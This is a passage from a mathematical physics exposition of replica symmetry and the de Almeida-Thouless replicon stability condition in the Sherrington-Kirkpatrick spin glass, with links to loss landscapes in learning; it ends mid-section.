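# Replica symmetry and the replicon stability condition as a test of learning landscapes

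## Random landscapes, replicas and overlaps

The replicon condition is a stability test that Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless published in 1978 for disordered magnets. It applies to minimisation problems with very many variables and an objective that depends on random quantities. Physicists call the simplest statistical description of such problems replica symmetry. The condition is a single inequality in a few averages that determines whether this description is stable. Researchers later applied it to training models on random data.

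A practical question in training is whether two runs of gradient descent on the same random data set, started from different random points, end in the same place. If the loss is strictly convex, they do, because it has at most one minimum. If it is not convex, the runs might reach the same minimum, two different minima that are equally good, or two of very different quality, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the formula for the loss. But when the number of parameters is large, random data sets of the same kind tend to produce loss surfaces with the same statistics, and the answer can then be the same for nearly all of them.

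The landscape is the function to minimise, either an energy or a training loss, seen as a surface over all settings of its variables. The disorder is whatever is random in that function but stays fixed during the minimisation.

### Two random landscapes

The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model has $N$ variables $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N$, called spins, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Its energy is

$$E(\sigma) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j ,$$

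where the couplings $J_{ij}$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. The couplings are the disorder. A positive $J_{ij}$ lowers the energy when spins $i$ and $j$ agree, a negative one when they differ. A field $h$ can also push every spin towards $+1$.

The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model began as a check on an earlier theory. Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson had modelled alloys such as gold with a little iron, in which the magnetic atoms freeze in a disordered pattern, but they needed several approximations to solve their model. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *50 years of spin glass theory*, recall that Sherrington wanted to test those approximations on a related model that could be solved exactly. A model in which every spin interacts with every other seemed likely to have an exact solution.

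*An informal introduction to the Parisi formula* (Mourrat, 2024) describes the problem using people instead of magnets. The task is to split $N$ people into two groups, given a number for how much each person likes each other person. If Ann likes Bob and Bob likes Carl, but Ann and Carl dislike each other, no split satisfies all three pairs. Physicists call this frustration. A greedy search repeatedly flips the spin (moves the person) that improves the total most, and it typically gets stuck at a configuration that is not the best but that no single flip improves. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, even if the goal is only a fixed fraction of the best value. The theory therefore deals with typical couplings rather than the worst ones.

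The other example is a linear model with $d$ parameters $w = (w_1,\dots,w_d)$ and $n$ training examples. Each example has an input $x_i$, a vector of $d$ independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/d$, and a label $y_i$. Training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average training loss plus any regularisation term:

$$R(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i - x_i\cdot w\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2d}\,\|w\|^2 .$$

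Here the data are the disorder. With $\ell(t)=t^2$ this is ridge regression, and the landscape has a single minimum. A loss that levels off for large errors limits the influence of a few corrupt labels, but it is not convex, so $R$ may have several minima. Montanari and Sen (2022), in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, list empirical risk minimisation among the natural sources of random functions to which spin-glass methods apply.

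The linear model's behaviour depends mainly on the sampling ratio $\alpha = n/d$, which the theory keeps fixed as $n$ and $d$ grow. This dependence can be sharp in a related problem, the binary perceptron, which classifies inputs by the sign of $x\cdot w$, with every weight equal to $+1$ or $-1$. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) reports that, for random labels in the limit of large systems, the probability that some choice of weights fits all the examples drops from 1 to 0 as $\alpha$ passes about 0.833.

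### Minima and temperature

At a critical point of a smooth landscape, the gradient is zero. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, give the curvature along its eigenvectors. The point is a minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and some negative. Descent can leave a saddle along a direction of negative curvature.

For a random landscape with large $d$, most eigenvalues of the Hessian form a continuous distribution called the bulk, and an outlier is a single eigenvalue outside it. A negative outlier at a point where the landscape otherwise curves upward gives descent one escape direction, whereas the number of escape directions is proportional to $d$ if the bulk extends below zero. The SK model has no Hessian because its spins cannot change by small amounts, so a local minimum is a configuration whose energy no single spin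 flip can lower.

Finding the minima of a random landscape directly is hard. Statistical physics takes a detour and puts a probability distribution on all configurations, the Gibbs measure:

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\beta E(\sigma) + h\sum_i\sigma_i\Big).$$

The number $\beta\ge 0$ is the inverse temperature, and the partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The field $h$ includes a factor $\beta$, so a physical field of strength $B$ corresponds to $h=\beta B$. For the linear model the analogous density is proportional to $\exp(-\beta n R(w))$. At $\beta=0$ and without a field, all configurations are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the measure shifts to lower heights in the landscape, and for each value of $\beta$ it is concentrated almost entirely at one height. In the zero-temperature limit $\beta\to\infty$, only the global minima remain.

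This minimisation is idealised, though, because the Gibbs measure weights configurations by their energy alone. An actual algorithm follows a path, and Scardecchia points out that its dynamics favour some solutions over others of the same energy. Results about the Gibbs measure therefore describe the bottom of the landscape, but do not establish whether gradient descent reaches it.

Most of what one wants to know about the Gibbs measure follows from the limit of $\frac1N\log Z$. I follow others in calling this limit the free energy, although physicists include a factor $-1/\beta$.

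We write $\phi$ for that limit, averaged over the disorder. With $h=0$, the energy per spin is $-\partial\phi/\partial\beta$ and the entropy per spin is $\phi-\beta\,\partial\phi/\partial\beta$. The logarithm must be taken before the average because $Z$ varies by factors exponential in $N$ from one draw of the couplings to the next, so a few rare draws dominate its mean. In contrast, $\frac1N\log Z$ converges to the same value for almost all draws.

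### Replicas and the replica trick

Replicas are configurations drawn independently from the Gibbs measure for the same disorder. The overlap of two replicas $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ is their normalised inner product,

$$R_{12} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma^1_i\sigma^2_i ,$$

or $w^1\cdot w^2/d$ in the linear model. Identical spin configurations have overlap 1. An overlap of 0 means that they agree on half the spins, as two unrelated configurations would. This turns the question about repeated runs into a number: at zero temperature, how much do two replicas overlap?

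Replicas also appear in the calculation of $\phi$, through what Parisi (2023), in *Nobel Lecture*, calls an "outrageous trick". It rests on the identity

$$\log Z = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{Z^r-1}{r}.$$

(Physicists usually write $n$ for this power; $r$ keeps it apart from the number of examples.) The average of $\log Z$ is out of reach, but for a whole number $r$ the average of $Z^r$ is not, because $Z^r$ is the partition function of $r$ copies of the system with the same couplings. Averaging over the Gaussian couplings, with $Q_{ab}$ for the overlap of copies $a$ and $b$, leaves each set of $r$ configurations with a weight that for $h=0$ is, to leading order,

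$$\exp\Big(N\Big[\frac{\beta^2 r}{4}+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a<b}Q_{ab}^2\Big]\Big).$$

The couplings no longer appear, but the copies, which did not interact before, now do. Their interaction favours large overlaps because all the copies shared the same couplings.

For large $N$ a single overlap matrix dominates the sum, and the next step is to assume a form for it. Replica symmetry (RS) is the assumption that every pair of distinct replicas has the same overlap, $Q_{ab}=q$. This is the obvious guess because relabelling the replicas doesn't change the formula.

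The last step lets $r$ go to 0, as if the formula for whole numbers held for all the numbers in between. Odd things happen on the way. There are $r(r-1)/2$ pairs of replicas, and for $r$ between 0 and 1 that count is negative, so that a maximum over $q$ turns into a minimum. What comes out is nevertheless an ordinary formula, which Kusuoka and Nakajima (2026), in *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, write as

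$$\phi_{\rm RS} = \log 2 + \mathbb{E}\log\cosh\big(\beta\sqrt q\,Z+h\big) + \frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-q)^2 ,$$

where $Z$ now stands for a standard Gaussian variable. Setting the derivative in $q$ to zero gives the RS equation:

$$q = \mathbb{E}\tanh^2\big(\beta\sqrt q\,Z+h\big).$$

The equation has a direct reading. Each spin feels a random effective field from all the others, Gaussian with a spread set by $q$, and a spin in a field $\beta\sqrt q\,Z+h$ has average value $\tanh(\beta\sqrt q\,Z+h)$. Two replicas share that average and are otherwise independent, so their overlap is its mean square. The $q$ that goes in must equal the $q$ that comes out. For $h>0$ there is exactly one solution. For $h=0$ the only solution up to $\beta=1$ is $q=0$, and beyond that a positive one takes over. (Without a field, flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so each configuration has a mirror image and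 overlaps come with both signs. A tiny field picks one of the two.)

Replica symmetry breaking (RSB) occurs when a single overlap cannot describe every pair of replicas. In one-step RSB, the replicas fall into groups, with overlap $q_1$ within a group and a smaller overlap $q_0$ between groups. Two replicas drawn at random have overlap $q_0$ with probability $m$ and $q_1$ otherwise.

Full RSB repeats the subdivision infinitely many times, splitting each group into smaller groups, so that the overlaps form a continuum. A function $q(x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1 replaces the number $q$, where $x$ is the probability that two replicas have an overlap of at most $q(x)$.

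### A negative entropy

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick used the RS assumption in 1975, and at low temperature it went wrong. The failure is easy to reproduce for $h=0$. When $\beta$ is large, $\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,Z)$ is close to 1 unless $Z$ lies within about $1/\beta$ of zero. So $q$ tends to 1, and $\beta(1-q)$ tends to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The last term of $\phi_{\rm RS}$ then tends to $1/(2\pi)$, and the first two together approach $\beta\sqrt q\,\mathbb{E}|Z|$, which is $\beta\sqrt{2/\pi}-1/\pi$ up to terms that vanish. In total,

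$$\phi_{\rm RS}\approx \beta\sqrt{2/\pi}-\frac{1}{2\pi}.$$

The energy per spin is therefore $-\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx-0.798$ and the entropy per spin $-1/(2\pi)\approx-0.16$.

A negative entropy is impossible here because the entropy of a distribution on a discrete set is an average of $-\log P$, and no probability exceeds 1. An entropy of $s$ per spin corresponds to roughly $e^{sN}$ configurations of $N$ spins. For 100 spins and $s=-1/(2\pi)$, this is about a ten-millionth of a configuration, but there is always at least one lowest-energy state.

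The energy is also wrong, though less obviously. In *Spin Glasses and Frustration*, Kirkpatrick (2014) recalls that it seemed plausible at the time and that it took two years of computer simulation to show it was too low by about 0.03. Schmidt and Oppermann (2008), in *New technique for replica symmetry breaking with application to the SK-model*, later computed the true value to many digits by subdividing the replicas in 200 steps, and found $-0.7632$ per spin. (Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's 2025 retrospective puts the simulated energy below the calculated one, but the simulated energy is the higher of the two.) The RS solution thus places the bottom of the landscape lower than it is for typical couplings. It also has $q=1$ there, which would mean that any two runs reaching the bottom end at the same configuration or at mirror images of each other.

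The mistake appears to lie in the assumed overlap matrix, since RSB removes the negative entropy. According to Parisi, one step of RSB raises the zero-temperature entropy from $-0.16$ to $-0.01$, and full RSB brings it to 0. Schmidt and Oppermann's calculations fit this, with an entropy that stays slightly negative at every finite number of steps and vanishes only as the number of steps goes to infinity. The limit $r\to0$ had been the natural suspect, and Kirkpatrick describes a 1976 workshop at Aspen whose main aim was to solve the model without replicas. Parisi's groups contained a fractional number of replicas, and a referee replied that the approach made no sense but the numbers were reasonable. Mathematicians have since confirmed the conclusion rigorously, and *The SK model is infinite step replica symmetry breaking at zero temperature* (2017) proves that no finite number of steps suffices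 at zero temperature.

Negative entropy is a late warning that the RS solution is wrong. Without a field, replica symmetry holds for $\beta<1$ and fails beyond $\beta=1$, but the RS entropy at that point is still $\log 2-\frac14\approx0.44$. The RS solution is therefore wrong over a range of temperatures where its entropy is positive. De Almeida and Thouless detected the error directly by checking whether the RS solution is stable against changes that make some pairs of replicas overlap more than others.

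## How de Almeida and Thouless derived the condition

The RS equation for $q$ sets to zero only the derivative for a change shared by all pairs of replicas, so it doesn't determine what happens when different pairs change by different amounts. *Replica Theory and Spin Glasses* (Morone, Caltagirone and colleagues, 2014), lecture notes from a course by Parisi, compares the problem to minimising a function with $g(x,y)=g(y,x)$. The minimum need not lie on the line $x=y$, though that is the natural place to look. For example, the lowest point of $g(x,y)=(x+y-2)^2-(x-y)^2$ on that line is $(1,1)$, but $g$ decreases when $x$ and $y$ move from there in opposite directions, which can't be seen from its values on the line.

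De Almeida and Thouless allowed each of the $r(r-1)/2$ pairs of replicas to have its own overlap and computed the curvature at the RS solution in every direction.

### The replicated free energy

After the average over the couplings, the weight of $r$ configurations depends on their squared overlaps. A Gaussian identity replaces each squared overlap by an integral over a number $Q_{ab}$, and the $N$ spin positions then no longer interact with each other. For large $N$,

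$$\mathbb{E}Z^r \approx \int dQ\; e^{-N S(Q)},$$

$$S(Q) = -\frac{\beta^2 r}{4}+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a<b}Q_{ab}^2-\log\sum_{\sigma^1,\dots,\sigma^r}\exp\Big(h\sum_a\sigma^a+\beta^2\sum_{a<b}Q_{ab}\,\sigma^a\sigma^b\Big).$$

The function $S$ is the replicated free energy. The sum inside the logarithm has $2^r$ terms because it runs over the states of the $r$ copies of one spin. Let $\langle\cdot\rangle$ be the average over these terms, weighted by the exponential. The first derivative of $S$ in $Q_{ab}$ is $\beta^2(Q_{ab}-\langle\sigma^a\sigma^b\rangle)$, so at a stationary point each overlap $Q_{ab}$ equals the average $\langle\sigma^a\sigma^b\rangle$ computed with these overlaps. Setting all overlaps equal and taking $r\to0$ recovers the RS equation.

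Now set $Q_{ab}=q+\eta_{ab}$ with small changes $\eta_{ab}$. The first-order terms vanish, and to second order

$$S(Q)\approx S_{\rm RS}+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{(ab),(cd)}G_{ab,cd}\,\eta_{ab}\,\eta_{cd},$$

$$G_{ab,cd}=\delta_{ab,cd}-\beta^2\Big(\langle\sigma^a\sigma^b\sigma^c\sigma^d\rangle-\langle\sigma^a\sigma^b\rangle\langle\sigma^c\sigma^d\rangle\Big),$$

where $\delta_{ab,cd}$ is 1 if the two pairs are the same and 0 otherwise. For a whole number $r$, the integral comes almost entirely from the lowest values of $S$, so the RS solution can describe it only if all eigenvalues of $G$ are non-negative. De Almeida and Thouless kept this rule for $r\to0$. Minima of $S$ can turn into maxima there, but the rule concerns the signs of the eigenvalues and not the value of $S$.

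The matrix is large (ten replicas have 45 pairs, which makes 2,025 entries), but relabelling the replicas does not change the RS solution. An entry can therefore depend only on how many replicas its two pairs have in common, and there are just three distinct values:

$$P = 1-\beta^2(1-q^2)\quad\text{(same pair)},$$
$$Q = -\beta^2(q-q^2)\quad\text{(one replica in common)},$$
$$R = -\beta^2(t-q^2)\quad\text{(no replica in common)}.$$

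Here $t=\mathbb{E}\tanh^4(\beta\sqrt q\,Z+h)$. ($Q$ and $R$ without subscripts are matrix entries, while $Q_{ab}$ and $R_{12}$ are still overlaps.) The formulas follow from $\sigma^a\sigma^a=1$. If the two pairs are the same, the product of four spins is 1. If they share only replica $a$, its two spins cancel and leave a product with average $q$. Only disjoint pairs need a four-spin average. For integer $r$, this average contains an extra weight $\cosh^r(\beta\sqrt q\,Z+h)$, which Obuchi (2010) writes out in *Role of the Finite Replica Analysis in the Mean-Field Theory*. The weight tends to 1 as $r\to0$.

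### Three families of changes

The symmetry also determines the eigenvectors. Morone and colleagues call the three families longitudinal, anomalous and replicon.

| Family | Changes in the overlaps | Multiplicity | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal | all pairs change equally | $1$ | $P+2(r-2)Q+\frac12(r-2)(r-3)R$ |
| Anomalous | $\eta_{ab}=v_a+v_b$ with $\sum_a v_a=0$ | $r-1$ | $P+(r-4)Q-(r-3)R$ |
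| Replicon | the changes at each replica add up to zero | $r(r-3)/2$ | $P-2Q+R$ |

The multiplicities add up to $r(r-1)/2$, so there are no other eigenvectors. A longitudinal change only shifts $q$ and preserves replica symmetry. An anomalous change gives some replicas a larger total overlap with the rest than others have. A replicon change keeps each replica's total overlap the same but raises its overlap with some replicas and lowers it with others. The name replicon comes from another 1978 paper, according to *Critical properties of disordered XY model on sparse random graphs* (2017).

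Replicon changes need at least four replicas, since the multiplicity $r(r-3)/2$ is zero for $r=3$. With four replicas, one such change raises the overlaps of pairs 12 and 34 by a small amount $\varepsilon$, lowers those of 13 and 24 by $\varepsilon$, and leaves 14 and 23 unchanged. Replica 1's overlap with replica 2 rises by $\varepsilon$ and its overlap with replica 3 falls by $\varepsilon$, so its changes sum to zero, as do those of the other three replicas.

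To apply the matrix to this change, start with the row for pair 12. The pair itself contributes $P\varepsilon$. Four pairs share one replica with it: 13 and 24, which each changed by $-\varepsilon$, and 14 and 23, which did not change. Together they contribute $-2Q\varepsilon$. The disjoint pair 34 contributes $R\varepsilon$. The result is

$$(P-2Q+R)\,\varepsilon .$$

The row for 13 gives the same result with a minus sign. In the row for 14, the four neighbouring pairs changed by $+\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, so their contributions cancel and the result is zero. The matrix therefore multiplies the whole pattern by $P-2Q+R$.

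The argument does not depend on having four replicas. If the changes at each replica add up to zero, the changes in the other pairs containing $a$ add up to $-\eta_{ab}$, as do those in the other pairs containing $b$. Together they contribute $-2Q\eta_{ab}$. The sum over all pairs is also zero, so the changes in the disjoint pairs add up to $+\eta_{ab}$.

De Almeida and Thouless found their replicon vectors by treating two replicas as special. For four replicas, their vector raises 12 and 34 by 2 units and lowers each of the other four pairs by 1. It is the sum of the pattern above and the same pattern with replicas 3 and 4 exchanged. Janzen and Engel (2010), in *Stability of the replica-symmetric saddle-point in general mean-field spin-glass models*, build such vectors more systematically, by making a change antisymmetric under two exchanges of replicas. The pattern above is of this type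 because it changes sign when replicas 1 and 4 are exchanged, and also when 2 and 3 are.

### The AT quantity

What remains is to insert the three entries. The terms in $q^2$ cancel, and

$$P-2Q+R = 1-\beta^2(1-2q+t) = 1-\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big(1-\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,Z+h)\big)^2 .$$

Since $1-\tanh^2=\operatorname{sech}^2$, the replicon eigenvalue is $1-A$ with

$$A=\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4\big(\beta\sqrt q\,Z+h\big).$$

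This is the AT quantity of the SK model, and the RS solution is locally stable when $A<1$. The other two eigenvalues both tend to $P-4Q+3R$ as $r\to0$. They exceed the replicon eigenvalue by $2(R-Q)=2\beta^2(q-t)$, which is never negative because $\tanh^4\le\tanh^2$. So the replicon eigenvalue is the first to reach zero, and checking $A$ is enough.

In this formula, a spin with average value $m$ contributes $(1-m^2)^2$ to the expectation. This is 1 for a spin that points either way equally often and close to 0 for one that is nearly frozen, so $A$ is $\beta^2$ times a measure of how many spins are not frozen. A field freezes spins and makes the RS solution more stable. Cooling also freezes them, but it increases $\beta^2$ too, and without a field the increase in $\beta^2$ outweighs the freezing.

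In zero field and for $\beta<1$, the overlap $q$ is zero and all three eigenvalues equal $1-\beta^2$, which reaches zero at $\beta=1$. Below the critical temperature $T=1/\beta=1$, the solution with $q>0$ replaces the one with $q=0$. Janzen and Engel expand the eigenvalues in $\tau=1-T$ and find that those outside the replicon family become positive again, growing like $2\tau$, while the replicon eigenvalue is about $-\frac43\tau^2$. A nonzero $q$ therefore removes the instability in the directions where all replicas stay equivalent or one differs from the rest, but not in the replicon directions. The RS equation already fixes $q$, so it cannot be adjusted to make those directions stable.

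The negative eigenvalue is small at first because it is quadratic in $\tau$. At $T=0.5$ without a field, the RS equation gives $q\approx0.53$ and hence $A\approx1.36$, which is well into the unstable range. The RS entropy is still positive at this temperature, at about $0.15$ per spin.

The same steps work for many other models, though the algebra can be much heavier. Janzen and Engel treat magnets in which each spin interacts strongly with only a few others. The random field on a spin is then not Gaussian, a single number $q$ no longer describes the RS solution, and the matrix of second derivatives has $2^r$ rows. Its eigenvectors still split into families under relabelling of the replicas, and the instability lies in the family that corresponds to the replicon changes above. *Critical Properties and Glass Transitions in Randomly Coupled Fields* (2026) follows the 1978 derivation step by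 step for a glass model, whose RS solution is also an unstable saddle in the glass phase.

### The AT line

The AT line is the set of temperatures and fields where $A=1$. To find it, one solves this equation together with the RS equation for $q$. The line starts at $\beta=1$, $h=0$. Lopatto (2026), in *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida—Thouless line in the Sherrington—Kirkpatrick model*, shows that it is a single smooth curve along which $h$ increases strictly with $\beta$, and proves that the line is exact for this model. Each temperature below 1 therefore has one critical field, and the RS solution is stable only in fields stronger than that.

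Near the starting point, $q$ and $h$ are small and both equations can be expanded. Write $s=\beta^2q$ for the variance of the random part of the field. To the order that matters, the RS equation becomes

$$T^2=1-2s+\tfrac{17}{3}s^2+\frac{h^2}{s},$$

and the condition $A=1$ becomes $T^2=1-2s+7s^2$. Subtracting one from the other gives $h^2=\frac43s^3$. Since $s\approx1-T$,

$$h^2\approx\tfrac43(1-T)^3 .$$

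At $T=0.9$ this approximation gives a field of about $0.037$. Solving the two equations numerically gives $h\approx0.043$, or a physical field of $B=Th\approx0.039$, so the approximation is somewhat low even this close to the critical temperature $T=1$. The critical field is small just below $T=1$ because the RS solution is only slightly unstable there, so a weak field is enough to restore stability.

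At low temperature it is better to use the physical field $B$. Almost every spin is then frozen, and $\operatorname{sech}^4(\beta(\sqrt q\,Z+B))$ is appreciable only where the total field on a spin is within about $T$ of zero. With $q\to1$, the Gaussian density at that point is $e^{-B^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the integral of $\operatorname{sech}^4$ is $4/3$. So

$$A\approx\frac{4\beta}{3\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-B^2/2},$$

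and the AT line approaches

$$T\approx\frac{4}{3\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-B^2/2}\approx0.53\,e^{-B^2/2}.$$

The critical field is about $1.8$ at $T=0.1$ and about $2.8$ at $T=0.01$. It grows without limit as $T\to0$, though only like the square root of a logarithm. At any fixed field, the RS solution is therefore unstable at low enough temperatures. Minimisation is the zero-temperature problem, so in the SK model a uniform field never makes the replica-symmetric description of the lowest configurations correct. The total field on a few spins is always close to zero, and these spins are enough to cause the instability.

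De Almeida and Thouless also considered couplings with a positive mean, which favour agreement among most spins. If the mean is large enough, the RS theory has an ordinary magnetic phase that turns into a spin glass on cooling. As *Critical properties of disordered XY model on sparse random graphs* explains, the instability appears at a higher temperature than this transition, so the RS solution is unstable in part of what Sherrington and Kirkpatrick had taken for the ordinary magnetic phase.

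### What diverges at the line

Curvature in the space of replica overlaps is an abstract quantity, but $1-A$ also controls something one could measure on a single system. Apply a small extra field to spin $j$ and record how much the average value $m_i$ of spin $i$ changes. The spin-glass susceptibility adds up the squares of these responses:

$$\chi_{\rm SG}=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial h_j}\right)^2=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\big(\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle-\langle\sigma_i\rangle\langle\sigma_j\rangle\big)^2 ,$$

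where the brackets now mean averages over the Gibbs measure. The squares are essential. In a frustrated system a push on one spin moves some of the others up and some down, and without the squares these responses largely cancel. Equivalently, apply independent random fields of variance $\varepsilon^2$ to all spins. The averages $m_i$ then move by a mean square of $\varepsilon^2\chi_{\rm SG}$.

A rough argument gives the size of $\chi_{\rm SG}$. A spin with average $m$ responds directly to its own field by a factor $1-m^2$, and the mean square of this is $\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4$. Its movement changes the fields on all the other spins. Each of these changes is small, with a squared coupling of order $1/N$, but there are $N$ of them, and together their squared responses are $\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4=A$ times the squared movement that caused them. Those spins disturb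 others in turn, and each round multiplies the total by $A$ again. Summing over the rounds,

$$\chi_{\rm SG}=\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4\,(1+A+A^2+\cdots)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4}{1-A}.$$

For $A<1$ a disturbance dies out. As $A$ approaches 1 it spreads farther, and at $A=1$ the sum diverges. In zero field above the critical temperature the formula reduces to $1/(1-\beta^2)$, which Janzen and Engel obtain from the replica calculation. This is about 5 at $\beta=0.9$ and about 50 at $\beta=0.99$. $A$ is also the convergence rate of an algorithm discussed later.

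The rough argument neglects correlations between successive rounds, but its result is correct. Kusuoka and Nakajima prove the formula for every positive field on the stable side of the AT line. They also show that the overlap of two replicas has Gaussian fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt N$ around $q$, with a variance that contains the term $3\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4/(1-A)$. The other terms in the variance have denominators with powers of $P-4Q+3R$, which is the common limit of the longitudinal and anomalous eigenvalues, and they stay finite at the line. So the eigenvalues that the replica calculation obtained from a limit with a fractional number of copies also appear in a theorem about two ordinary replicas.

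Obuchi connects the two sides of the calculation more directly by taking several replicas with the same couplings and adding a weak attraction that lowers the energy when they agree. The change in their overlap per unit of attraction is proportional to $1/(1-A)$, just as a constant force near any minimum causes a larger displacement when the minimum is flatter. Obuchi then expands in the attraction and shows that the same response is proportional to $\chi_{\rm SG}$. The RS solution therefore becomes unstable exactly where the spin-glass susceptibility diverges.

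The solution is therefore also sensitive to its disorder near the line. If each coupling changes by a small independent random amount of variance $\varepsilon^2/N$, this adds a field $\beta\sum_j\delta J_{ij}\,m_j$ to spin $i$. The field has variance $\beta^2\varepsilon^2q$, and the mean-square change in the averages $m_i$ is about $\beta^2\varepsilon^2q\,\chi_{\rm SG}$. Far from the line, slightly different couplings produce a slightly different solution, but when $A$ is close to 1, a much smaller change is enough to rearrange it.

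Experimenters cannot apply a separate field to each atom, so they cannot measure $\chi_{\rm SG}$ directly. But in zero field it determines the leading nonlinear term in the magnetisation of the whole sample. If the magnetisation in a weak uniform field $B$ is $\chi B-\chi_{\rm nl}B^3$, then $\chi_{\rm nl}=\beta^3(\chi_{\rm SG}-\frac23)$. Obuchi reproduces measurements on gold with 1.5% iron, the kind of alloy that Edwards and Anderson set out to explain. In these, the ordinary susceptibility $\chi$ has only a cusp at the freezing temperature, while $\chi_{\rm nl}$ diverges.

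### From the instability to Parisi's solution

The 1978 calculation showed that the RS solution was wrong below the line, but not what should replace it. A negative eigenvalue gives the very many directions in which $S$ decreases, but it does not determine how far to move along them or which pattern of overlaps results.

Albanese (2024), in *About the AT line in Replica Symmetry Breaking assumptions for spin glasses*, notes that the method is also hard to extend beyond the RS solution, and that it assumes a continuous transition, in which new overlap values split off gradually from $q$. It tests only small changes, so it cannot detect a better solution some distance away.

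Albanese builds on another derivation, which Fabio Toninelli published in 2002 and which is closer to Parisi's scheme. It compares the RS free energy with the one-step RSB free energy when the second overlap value is rare. Suppose that a small fraction $\epsilon$ of replica pairs have overlap $q+\delta$ instead of $q$. To leading order, Parisi's formula for the free energy $\phi$ changes by

$$\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,(1-A)\,\epsilon\,\delta^2 .$$

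The true $\phi$ is the minimum of this formula over all distributions of the overlap. For $A>1$ the change is negative, so even a few pairs with a slightly different overlap improve on the RS solution. This gives the same line without a matrix of second derivatives, but it requires the one-step formula, which nobody knew in 1978.

Parisi's scheme removes the instability step by step. Morone and colleagues report that near the zero-field critical point, one step of RSB shrinks the negative replicon eigenvalue by a factor of nine, from $-\frac43\tau^2$ to $-\frac4{27}\tau^2$. The one-step solution is still unstable, but more steps reduce the instability further, which was part of the reason for taking infinitely many.

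Thouless and colleagues tested the result in 1980, in *Stability and susceptibility in Parisi's solution of a spin glass model*. They examined full RSB near the critical temperature. Under their sign convention for the free energy, a stable solution has no positive second-order terms, and they found none. They also found that the susceptibility to changes in the overlaps is infinite throughout the spin-glass phase, whereas in the RS solution it diverges only on the AT line. An infinite susceptibility means that the free energy has zero curvature in some directions, so Parisi's solution is only marginally stable at every temperature they considered below the transition.

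## When the condition is exact and when it misses a transition

The replicon condition tests only small changes to the RS solution, so even if $A<1$ there could be a better solution farther away. This never happens in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, as mathematicians finished proving in 2026, but it does happen in some closely related models, where the replicon condition then misses the transition.

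### Moving a few pairs to any overlap

One can derive the replicon condition, as above, by moving a small fraction $\epsilon$ of replica pairs from $q$ to a nearby overlap $t$ and checking whether the value of Parisi's formula goes down. Jagannath and Tobasco (2015), in *Some Properties of the Phase Diagram for Mixed p-Spin Glasses*, let $t$ be anything from 0 to 1. For the SK model, the value changes to first order by $\epsilon\,(G(t)-G(q))$, where

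$$G(t)=\frac{\beta^2}{2}\int_t^1\big(\Gamma(s)-s\big)\,ds .$$

Replica symmetry holds exactly when $G$ has its global minimum at $t=q$. Checking small $\epsilon$ is enough because Parisi's formula is strictly convex in the distribution, as Auffinger and Chen proved, so moving more pairs can't lower the formula's value if moving a few doesn't. But $G$ need not be convex in $t$, so how far the pairs move still matters.

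The function $\Gamma(t)$ is the overlap that the theory returns for a rare pair of replicas when the input overlap is $t$. To compute it, let $X_t$ be the field on a single spin, which starts at $h$ and gains independent Gaussian increments with total variance $\beta^2t$, until at $t=q$ it has the distribution $\beta\sqrt q\,Z+h$ from the RS equation. For $t\le q$, the two replicas share the field up to $X_t$ and receive separate increments after that, and $\Gamma(t)$ is the mean product of their two values of $\tanh X_q$. For $t\ge q$, they also share the field beyond $q$, and $\Gamma(t)=\mathbb{E}\tanh^2X_t$. Beyond $q$, the field also drifts away from zero at rate $\beta^2\tanh X_t$.

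At $t=q$ the RS equation gives $\Gamma(q)=q$, so $G'(q)=0$. The slope of $\Gamma$ at this point is $\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4(\beta\sqrt q\,Z+h)$, which is $A$, and therefore

$$G''(q)=\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,(1-A).$$

In a plot of $\Gamma(t)$ against $t$, the curve meets the diagonal at $q$ with slope $A$. If $A<1$, it passes from above the diagonal to below it, and $q$ is a local minimum of $G$. The global test depends on the rest of the curve. If $\Gamma$ rises above the diagonal again to the right of $q$, and the area between the curve and the diagonal is larger there than where $\Gamma$ was below, $G$ falls below $G(q)$ and replica symmetry fails.

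### How the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick case was settled

Toninelli's *About the Almeida-Thouless transition line* gives a short proof that $\phi<\phi_{\rm RS}$ when $A>1$. It combines the one-step comparison described earlier with Francesco Guerra's inequality, in which the average of $\frac1N\log Z$ is at most the value of Parisi's formula at any distribution, for every $N$. The one-step value is below $\phi_{\rm RS}$ when $A>1$, so $\phi$ is too. The argument needs only Guerra's bound, not the later theorem that the minimum of Parisi's formula equals $\phi$.

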